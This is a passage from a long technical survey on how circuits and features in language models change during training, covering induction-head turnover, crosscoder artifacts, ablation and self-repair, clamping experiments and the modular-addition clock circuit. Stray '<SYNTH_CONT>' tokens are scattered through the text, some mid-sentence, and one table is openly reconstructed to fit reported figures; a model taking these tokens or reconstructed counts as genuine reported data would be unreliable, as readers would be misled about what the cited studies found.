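Within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of training, the screen found two thirds of the heads in the final circuit, but also heads that later dropped out. The overlap between the first and final circuits was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 at other selectivity thresholds from 30 to 100.

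Xu reports these overlaps and the sizes of the final circuits. The other numbers in this table are head counts that fit the paper's figures:

| Model | Heads at formation | Of these, dropped out | Joined later | Heads at the end | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| Pythia | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |

OLMo and Pythia have the same overlap, even though OLMo kept its original head and Pythia lost most of its original heads. The overlap is still much higher than chance. Two random sets of five and three heads, drawn from Pythia's 128, would share only about 0.1 heads on average.

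Many heads changed too much for the choice of threshold to explain the turnover. The ratios of the two most selective heads in OLMoE's first circuit fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training. A Pythia head outside the first circuit reached 113.

Attention sinks are heads that put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and every head that became a sink remained one. The turnover among induction heads was therefore not part of a general drift in all heads' attention patterns.

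### Heads that fail the screen but still matter

A head that no longer attends to B may still help the model predict it. Xu tested this by setting the output of selected heads to zero and measuring the change in accuracy on the artificial sequences. As a control, Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Ablated heads | What they became | Change at formation (points) | Change at the end (points) |
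|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia's three dropouts | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE's dropouts | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| One OLMoE dropout alone | Attention sink | Not given | −0.3 |
| Another OLMoE dropout alone | Duplicate-token head | Not given | −3.1 |

The heads that dropped out in Pythia were no longer used by the end of training, since ablating them then did no more harm than ablating random heads. The OLMoE head whose ablation still caused a 3.1-point drop had changed roles. Its selectivity for induction had fallen from 156 to 1, and it had become a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token that followed it. Xu argues that finding the earlier occurrence is itself a step of induction, so the head had changed roles within the circuit.

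Another OLMoE head supports this interpretation. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never passed the induction screen, but ablating it at the end of training reduced performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. A screen for one attention pattern can therefore miss parts of a circuit, including heads that have changed roles. The ablations show that the model depends on these two heads, but not how other components use their outputs.

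A loss of 3.1 points is large here, because the models predicted B correctly in only about 4 to 5 percent of the sequences at the end of training. This low accuracy also complicates Xu's conclusion that the ability itself stayed stable. Ablation lowered the accuracy of Pythia and OLMoE by more than 10 points at formation, so they must have scored above 10 percent then. They apparently became worse at this artificial test, which might not reflect their performance on ordinary text.

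Xu studied only one training run per model and expects different heads to drop out in other runs. OLMoE was the only model in which induction heads became duplicate-token heads, so the study cannot show how common this change is.

### Stable behavior with changing parts

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found turnover in a circuit while the model continued to perform well. They tested whether Pythia models continue phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Pythia 1B got 99.0 percent of the test pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8 percent at the end of training (step 143,000).

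At step 2,000, two heads in the last layer carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural to the position of the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it remained so. The study also covered ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model. No model had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

The neurons that supplied the information changed much less. At step 18,000, a set of 21 neurons at the subject was enough to account for at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. Early in training, the important neurons worked mostly through one of the last-layer heads. As the new head grew stronger, they came to work mostly through the new head.

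Ablating the new head can show whether it had simply joined an intact older route. Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference as the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong verbs, which was 3.21 at step 2,000 and 3.48 at the end of training. If the old route still worked as before, ablating the new head at the end of training should have left a preference of about 3.21, but the preference fell to 1.15. The model had therefore restructured the route, although it kept most of the neurons that fed it.

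Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had earlier found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that heads can exchange roles while the procedure stays the same. One of their tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one head that copied the right name stopped doing so after about 30 billion training tokens, but the model could still do the task.

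They then measured how much several Pythia models relied on each step of the procedure: detecting the repeated name, turning attention away from it, and promoting the other name. Once the circuit had formed, these measures did not change dramatically. Individual heads changed roles or stopped contributing, but the steps and their order stayed the same. Whether this counts as restructuring depends on whether the parts are heads or steps, so researchers need to choose one level before they compare checkpoints.

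In all of these studies, much of the turnover happened after the model had gained the ability, so that later turnover cannot explain the original jump. This is another reason to compare checkpoints from just before and just after the jump.

### Competing strategies that share a circuit

A network can also switch strategies while keeping half of a circuit. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with two layers of attention heads to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labeled characters and then an unlabeled third. One of the labeled characters always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

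At first, the network mainly used in-context learning, finding the matching character in the sequence and copying the label beside it. Later it switched to a hybrid strategy. It had learned which label belonged to each class, so it found that label in the sequence and copied it.

Both strategies give the right answer on ordinary sequences. To tell them apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence. Early in training, the network mostly answered with the label that was now beside the matching character. By the end, it answered with the label it had learned during training.

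Singh and colleagues tested which layer had changed by taking checkpoints from throughout training and replacing each one's second layer with the one from the end of training. This made little difference to the behavior of checkpoints from after the initial learning phase, so the same second layer could serve both strategies. Its heads copied a label to the output in both. The first layer changed from heads that attended to the previous token during in-context learning to heads in which each token attended mainly to itself.

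By the definitions used here, the switch was restructuring, because the first-layer heads changed roles. Deleting their new behavior would not restore the old one. But combining an early first layer with the final second layer restored the old strategy, because the second layer had kept its role.

The Jaccard overlap could be 1 despite this switch in strategy, since the same heads might belong to the circuit before and after it. In the models that Tigges and colleagues studied, by contrast, some heads changed but the procedure stayed the same.

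The hybrid strategy eventually replaced in-context learning, but it also seems to have helped in-context learning appear. When the researchers randomized the labels so that only in-context learning could work, a new network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly if they gave it the second layer from the end of an ordinary training run and kept that layer fixed.

That layer might have helped only because in-context learning had shaped it earlier. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained another network on data that allowed only the hybrid strategy, and used its second layer instead. This layer also helped, but only when taken from a checkpoint between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. They suggest that later versions had become too specialized. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition".

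They reproduced the pattern in a small mathematical model with four vectors. The vector **a** stands for the part that only in-context learning uses, **d** for the part that only the hybrid uses, and **b** and **c** for the parts they share. Stars mark the values that the model has to learn, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next:

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

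The loss L can fall when either strategy improves, because the formula multiplies their errors. Because of the constant μ, in-context learning alone can never bring the loss to zero, and the last term penalizes keeping both **a** and **d**. In the simulation, **d** had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20 each, which made **d** slower to learn. The model first learned **a** almost completely, but **a** then returned to zero as **d** replaced it.

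The formula also predicts that in-context learning should persist if it is as good as the hybrid (μ = 0). To test this in transformers, the researchers made the matching character in the sequence identical to the third character, so that it was easier to find. In-context learning then persisted. This supports the idea that the two strategies compete, though the formula assumes that they share parts.

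### Tracking features with crosscoders

Researchers can ask the same questions about features as about heads. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. But separate dictionaries for each checkpoint are hard to compare because, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains, each dictionary numbers its features differently, and different random starts lead to partly different features.

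Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or models at once. When researchers apply a crosscoder to checkpoints, it approximates the activation *a* of checkpoint *c* on input *x* as:

aᶜ(x) ≈ bᶜ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢᶜ

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly feature *i* fires on the input, and in the basic version it is the same number for every checkpoint. The vector *d*ᵢᶜ is the feature's direction at checkpoint *c*, and *b*ᶜ is a constant. The length of *d*ᵢᶜ indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. For two checkpoints, researchers can compare the lengths with a ratio:

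r = ‖dᵢ²‖ / (‖dᵢ¹‖ + ‖dᵢ²‖)

The superscripts 1 and 2 refer to the earlier and later checkpoints. A ratio near 0 means the feature vanished, near 1 means it is new, and near 0.5 means both checkpoints have it. A feature can change direction between checkpoints and still count as the same feature, because the crosscoder identifies it by the inputs on which it fires.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were already present in the randomly initialized network and mostly faded during training. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Some of these appeared abruptly and others gradually, and most lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints.

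Around step 1,000, most features also rotated to directions almost perpendicular to their earlier ones. Later they rotated much more slowly. A readout fitted before the rotation would probably fail after it, but such a failure is weak evidence of restructuring so early in training. The long lifetimes of the later features fit completion better.

A feature can persist while its influence on a task changes. Ge and colleagues examined sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which a phrase separates the subject from the verb. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that detected the end of the phrase. Three features related to such phrases were each the most influential at different points in training.

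Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured this influence by estimating how much the model's preference for the right verb would fall if they set each feature to zero. They divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints to get the feature's share at each one. In Pythia 1B, they compared checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. A feature for the noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, while a feature for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

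Accuracy on the grammar test had risen from near chance to above 90 percent by 4 billion tokens and then changed little. The last two checkpoints shared many important features, but other features mattered at only one of them. Features for particular word fragments tended to fade, and features for broader grammatical categories became more important. So the model kept changing how it handled agreement even though its accuracy stayed about the same.

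The two measures are most useful together. If a feature has the same length at two checkpoints but influences the answer only at the later one, the network probably gained a way to use an existing feature, which would fit completion by a new readout. However, the influence shares ignore whether an effect helps or hurts. A feature that supported the right verb early and opposed it equally strongly later would have equal shares at both checkpoints. The estimates also use gradients to approximate the effect of removing each feature, so they need confirmation from direct ablations.

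### When shared features look new

A crosscoder can also classify a feature as new when it was there all along. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this error to the training penalty that many crosscoders use to keep the number of active features small. For two models, the penalty on a feature is:

f × (‖d¹‖ + ‖d²‖)

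One error is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a feature's direction from the model where the feature is weaker. Suppose a feature always fires with strength 1, and its direction has a true length of 0.2 in the old model and 1 in the new one. For each model, the crosscoder learns the length *x* that minimizes (true length − *x*)² + 0.5*x*, which is 0 for the old model and 0.75 for the new one. The ratio *r* is then 1, which means "new", although the old model already had the feature at a fifth of its later length.

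The other error is latent decoupling, in which the dictionary represents a shared feature with a separate entry for each model. The penalty is *f*‖*d*¹‖ + *f*‖*d*²‖ whether the feature has one shared entry or two separate ones, so it does not favor the shared entry. An unchanged feature can therefore look like an old one that vanished and a new one that replaced it. This error is especially serious here because the apparent replacement can be mistaken for evidence of restructuring.

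Minder and colleagues looked for both errors in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature that seemed to exist only in the chat model, they calculated how much of it would best fit the base model's activity. This amount should be close to zero if the feature is truly new. Most of the 3,176 apparently new features failed the test.

The researchers then trained a crosscoder using BatchTopK, which keeps a limited number of the most active features and does not penalize the lengths of their directions. Most of its apparently new features passed. They also added features to the base model's activity and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. For this test, they used the length ratio to rank the candidate features by how specific they were to the chat model. Adding the top half removed 50 percent of the difference in predictions over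 the first nine tokens they measured, compared with 6 percent for the bottom half. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that mattered most.

These errors could also affect studies of pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, so some features they found at only one checkpoint may have existed at others. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty that also depends on length, but they checked their results by using probes to predict from a checkpoint's activity whether a feature would fire. The probes made larger errors at checkpoints where the feature's direction was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error. This suggests that short directions usually reflected weak or absent features.

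Features found in only one model can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to fire often and on unrelated inputs, so a researcher may not be able to say what the network gained.

Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs, and a better training method does not remove this ambiguity. A new feature suggests completion, while a change in what an old one encodes suggests restructuring. To tell them apart, a researcher could look for an old feature that had nearly the same direction as the new one just before the jump and faded as the new one grew. If the components that produced the old feature now produce the new one, the network has probably reused them to encode a different property.

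## What removing or supplying a part can show

Comparing checkpoints can show which features and components changed during a jump. Removing or supplying parts tests the definitions of completion and restructuring more directly, because the two also differ in what happens when a researcher undoes the change.

### The pattern each explanation predicts

A full test needs checkpoints from before and after the jump, an old task the network could already do, and a new task it could do only afterwards. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that the two imagined networks would have. In the disconnected network, the old part is the code for size and the new part is the connection. In the recoded network, the old part is the memory of the training pairs and the new part is the ordered line.

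| Network and task | Before: intact | Before: old part removed | After: intact | After: new part removed | After: old part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected, unseen pairs (new task) | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Disconnected, counting sequences (old task) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Recoded, unseen pairs (new task) | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Recoded, training pairs (old task) | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

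Removing the new part reduces performance on the new task to chance in both networks. As the definitions predict, they differ only on the old task, which the disconnected network can still do and the recoded network can't.

Removing the old part gives less reliable evidence. The disconnected network still depends on its code for size, while the recoded network no longer uses its old memory. But if the recoded network had reused its memory components to read positions off the line, it would depend on them too.

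The columns for the period after the jump can't distinguish restructuring from completion without evidence from earlier checkpoints. Suppose a third network ended training with exactly the same weights as the recoded one but had never memorized the training pairs. Removing its ordered line would return it to its earlier state, so its change would be completion. Yet the two networks would respond identically to every ablation at the final checkpoint.

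*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) applies this kind of deletion test to a loss instead of a gain. Early in training, language models go through a transition in which they develop heads specialized for syntax and induction. After it, their predictions match people's reading behavior less well. If those heads caused the decline, removing them should undo it. The researchers removed each head of a small Pythia model, one at a time, and could not attribute the decline to specific heads. This fits restructuring, but it also fits the addition of several heads that can stand in for one another, since the others remained after each removal.

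### How two parts depend on each other

Removing two parts separately and then together shows how they depend on each other. If Δ is the loss of accuracy after a removal, the interaction between parts A and B is:

I = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Suppose a network always picks the largest of five numbers. If removing a part leaves it choosing at random, its accuracy falls by 80 percentage points, to 20 percent.

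| Arrangement | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(A and B) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In series: B needs what A produces | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 − 80 − 80 = −80 |
| Redundant: either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 − 0 − 0 = +80 |

If A is the new part and B is an old one, a negative interaction is consistent with the network having gained a missing link. It is also consistent with restructuring, since an old part whose role has changed can be in series with the new part too.

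A positive interaction can show that an old part still works even though it seems unused. For example, the recoded network counts as completion if it keeps its labels and memory alongside the ordered line. In that version, removing either route alone would not lower the score on the training pairs, but removing both would lower it by 50 points, so the interaction would be +50.

Accuracy can distort the interaction because it rarely falls far below chance, no matter how many parts a researcher removes. Many researchers instead measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

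Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, did this in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task that Tigges and colleagues also used. They replaced the activity of attention heads with activity from a different prompt. All 36 pairs between the heads that detect the repeated name and those that turn attention away from it had negative interactions, as parts in series should. One backup head raised the correct name's lead by 0.05 in the intact model but by 0.31 after the researchers disabled the main heads that copy the name, so its interaction with them was +0.26.

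Redundancy can also hide a circuit entirely. In the small networks that Singh and colleagues trained for their 2024 study of induction heads, accuracy stayed at around 98 percent whether they removed the strongest induction head or kept it and removed the other seven heads in its layer. A researcher who removed only one head at a time could have concluded that none of them mattered.

The timing of the test therefore matters. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) describes removing single heads from models that had just learned to copy repeated sequences. In the smallest model, a previous-token head and an induction head were the only two necessary heads. By the end of training, no single head in the two larger models met the same criterion. Which head is necessary can also change. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that in a 14-million-parameter model, removing one head hurt the interpretation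 of ambiguous words early in training, while removing another hurt it later. Xu also found heads that were necessary at first and idle by the end.

### When other components compensate

After a researcher removes a component, later components receive different input and may change in ways that make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. To measure it, researchers compare a component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the right token, with the total drop in that score when they remove the component. For example, if a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

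In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 prompts about facts, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more, an effect they named after the monster that grew new heads. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later components restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model's training never randomly switched off units, so it hadn't learned to compensate that way.

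A network can compensate for a removed part without having a backup for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an early component that adds *x* to a score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, which leaves 0.3*x*. If a researcher removes the first component, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*.

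This arrangement also produces a positive interaction. Removing the first component costs 0.3*x*, removing the second improves the score by 0.7*x*, and removing both costs 0.3*x*:

I = 0.3x − 0.3x − (−0.7x) = +0.7x

Removing an opposing component improves the score, while removing a true backup alone does little. A researcher can use this difference to avoid mistaking opposition for redundancy.

Another part of self-repair comes from normalization, the step in which a transformer rescales its activity to a standard size. Removing a large contribution shrinks the total, so the network divides the remaining activity by a smaller number and enlarges it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offset roughly 30 percent of a removed head's direct effect on average, though self-repair varied greatly from token to token.

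Researchers disagree about how much of the rest comes from backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that removal mostly releases an opposition that was there all along. They studied models that judge statements true or false, and changed the signal of one or two important neurons by degrees instead of deleting it. At a dose λ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is reversed. Within this range, they describe the contribution of a later unit as a straight line:

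E(λ) = E(0) + γλ

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a reliable slope γ, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at two others, typically to within 9 percent of the response's range. If a backup switched on only when the signal failed, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise.

The evidence from other tasks is more mixed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from a Pythia model one after another. The opposition faded almost to zero, but backup heads also contributed more. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small, and the right name's lead fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing those heads together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Weaker opposition and stronger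 backup probably both compensate for removed heads, in proportions that depend on the task and the model.

Gong and colleagues also propose a way to find hidden backups. They measure how much removing each head changes the output, first in the intact model and then after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much this effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backups. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

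The same procedure could help classify a jump. A researcher would remove the new part and test each old part again. If the old parts became as important for the old task as before the jump, the earlier system would still be in place.

### Unnatural activity and fair comparisons

Removing a component can also cause damage unrelated to its function. An attention head's output consists of an average, which is the same for every input, and a variation around it. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, setting the output to zero removes both, while replacing it with its average removes only the variation. If later layers rely on the average, zeroing the head disrupts them even when the variation carries nothing useful.

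There are several alternatives to zero:

- **Mean ablation** inserts the component's average output over a set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** inserts its output on another input, so the inserted activity is at least something the component really produces.
- **Optimal ablation** inserts the constant that does the least damage. According to *MIB* (2025), researchers start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent to minimize the model's loss.

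Any replacement value can distort the result. An average may be a value that no input produces, and an output taken from one prompt may not fit the rest of the network's activity on another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that unusual activity can switch on hidden pathways that play no role in normal operation. A network might then seem to lose its old abilities because of the disturbance, and a researcher might wrongly infer restructuring. The inference is safer if several replacement values give the same result.

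Removing almost any ten heads from a model will do some harm, so the usual control removes the same number of heads at random. For a stricter control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. Removing these sets exposed the known backups no better than chance, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

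A sudden removal also gives the rest of the system no time to adjust. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites zebra finches as a comparison: temporarily silencing one of their song regions disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Similarly, a network that fails right after an ablation may have been able to learn the task without the missing part. Testing this requires an intervention during training.

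### Supplying a part to an earlier checkpoint

Adding a part to an old checkpoint tests something different from removing it later. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that removing parts one at a time finds those that work in series but misses redundant ones. Restoring parts one at a time to a disrupted network finds the redundant ones, but it misses parts in series because each has no effect without the others.

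If the disconnected network had lacked two connections in series, supplying either one alone to its old checkpoint would have changed nothing. A failed transplant is therefore weak evidence of restructuring until the researcher has also tried supplying several parts together.

In real models, supplying a missing part often works only partially. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a period in training when models do worse than chance at completing sentences with the right name. They already copy repeated names, which produces the wrong answer, but the components that later suppress this copying are still weak. When the researchers gave an early model the mature version of those components, it behaved somewhat more like the mature model. The missing part therefore explains some of the later improvement, but other things must also have changed.

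A transplant can also fail because the rest of the network doesn't use the directions in which the new part puts its output. Singh and colleagues took the trained first layer of one network and trained a new second layer on top of it. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random starting values than when they came from different ones, although each first layer did the same job. This problem affects any transplant between separately trained networks, including transfers of embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. It should be less severe between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because they share a history.

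### Clamping parts during training

Singh and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched directions by fixing activity instead of weights. Their method, clamping, holds one step of a computation at its finished form from the start of training while the network learns the rest. If the jump then comes earlier, becomes more gradual or disappears, having to learn the clamped step was slowing the network down.

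A simple model shows the logic. Suppose a network has to learn three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose product should be 1, and its loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². Gradient descent then changes *a* at the rate:

rate of change of a = bc(1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, so the loss barely changes at first. As the numbers grow, they speed each other up, and the loss suddenly drops. Clamping *c* at 1 raises the initial rate to about 0.1, which shortens the plateau. Clamping both *b* and *c* raises it to 0.9. The rate then falls steadily as *a* approaches 1, so the loss declines smoothly.

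The real networks had almost the same character-labeling task as those in the later study of competing strategies, but the labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the networks could not memorize them. At first they just picked one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy then jumped to nearly 100 percent as induction heads formed.

For the clamping experiments, the researchers used a network with a single active head in its second layer.

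| What they clamped | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step (attending to the previous token and passing it on) | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
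| The first-layer step and copying | Almost smoothly |
| The first-layer step and matching | Smoothly, with no jump |

From this pattern, Singh and colleagues identified three subcircuits that together produce the jump. The first passes each token's identity to the next position, the second matches the current character with an earlier one, and the third copies the label. Earlier work focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

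Which subcircuit takes longest to learn depends on the data. When the researchers used more kinds of characters, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. When they used more labels, copying took longer but matching did not. The jump came later in both cases. The "last part" of an ability may therefore differ between two networks that end up with the same circuit.

Patching a finished part into saved checkpoints gives different information from supplying that part throughout training. The researchers also supplied perfect matching to each checkpoint of an ordinary training run. The network's performance still jumped across checkpoints, whereas the loss fell smoothly when they clamped matching from the beginning. In the ordinary run, copying had developed slowly because the unfinished matching gave it little to learn from.

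These results support a completion-like account in which several parts grow together and their product rises suddenly. They don't show that every part kept its role. In ordinary training, first-layer heads directly helped reduce the loss early on but no longer did by the end. Clamping replaces the activity of such a part from the start, so it can't show what the part would otherwise have done. Clamping the first layer also kept apart two signals that the network normally mixes, which made the rest of the task somewhat easier.

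### Whether an early part is an ingredient or a rival

A part that appears shortly before an ability may be a component of that ability or may compete with it. Suppressing the part during training can distinguish these cases, because doing so should weaken the ability if the part is a component and strengthen it if the two compete.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran this test on BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. BERT is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. During training, some of its heads abruptly developed syntactic attention, meaning they attended to a word's grammatical neighbors, such as the adjective that describes a noun. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

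To control the attention pattern, the researchers added a term to the usual loss L₀:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(x, y)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three training runs after 100,000 steps. For the language tasks, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a standard set.

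| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | Language tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training lowered the grammar score and prevented its sudden rise, so syntactic attention seems to contribute to grammatical ability. But the model still scored 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5, so it had learned a good deal of grammar by other means. Chen and colleagues' claim that syntactic attention is necessary is therefore too strong for the test as a whole.

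Syntactic attention also seemed to compete with another strategy. When it was suppressed, the loss began to drop at around step 6,000, earlier than usual, which suggests that the models had found a different strategy sooner. Promoting syntactic attention throughout training produced the worst loss and did not improve grammar. Suppressing it briefly produced a slightly better model and made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty was removed, although the advantage faded with longer training.

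If the suppression continued after the models had adopted the alternative strategy, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never came, even once the researchers lifted the penalty. Performance was worst when the researchers lifted the penalty while the models were still adopting that strategy.

The penalty discourages attention between grammatical neighbors for any purpose, so blocked information could explain some of the damage in the models under constant suppression. It can't explain why models that had been free of the penalty for tens of thousands of steps still didn't develop the pattern.

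Whether something is an ingredient or a rival depends on what it is compared with and when. Syntactic attention supported grammar while it competed with another way of predicting words. In a later study, Singh and colleagues found a similar mixture, in which two strategies shared a layer and one eventually displaced the other. The change fits completion if the network keeps an ingredient in its role, but it is restructuring if a rival takes over the components of an older strategy.

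An early part can also be a scaffold, which helps build an ability and is then no longer needed. To identify one, a researcher needs both kinds of intervention. Suppressing a scaffold during training should delay or prevent the ability, while removing it after the ability has formed should leave the ability intact.

*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) comes close to such a test. A small transformer learned a task in three phases, each with its own circuit. Networks restricted to one phase's circuit plateaued at that phase's accuracy. When the researchers supplied the third circuit from the start, the network reached 100 percent accuracy in a single step. The third circuit can therefore work without the first two. They may still have helped it form during normal training, which this experiment couldn't rule out because the researchers supplied the third circuit ready-made. Blocking the first two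 circuits in an otherwise ordinary training run would show whether the third can form without them.

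## Modular addition as a test case

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. It is the best-understood case of grokking, so all the tests described so far can be tried on it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 150 − 113 = 37.

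The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of the training pairs right. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 percent. The researchers then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds.

### Addition on a clock

The finished network places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. The same method works on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

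The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It combines the cosines and sines using two trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 8, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is −0.87. For 7, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock again.

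The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbors 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the answer. Using several circles solves this. On a circle with frequency *k*, adding 1 moves a number *k* places around instead of one. If the 12-hour clock gets a second circle with frequency 5, then 2 and 4 score −0.87 on it, for a total of 0 across both circles. The right answer scores 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 5, score only 1.

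The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its score for a candidate *c* was approximately:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each αₖ is the strength of one frequency. The formula accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. The embedding provides the cosines and sines, the attention heads and neurons combine them, and the output weights compare the result with each candidate answer. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency.

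Ablations confirmed that the network depends on these circles. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 percent.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues followed the clock circuit through training by separating each checkpoint's output scores into waves of different frequencies. The restricted loss is the network's error with only the waves that the clock circuit uses. The excluded loss is its error on the training pairs with only the five key frequencies removed, so measuring it amounts to repeating the deletion test at every checkpoint.

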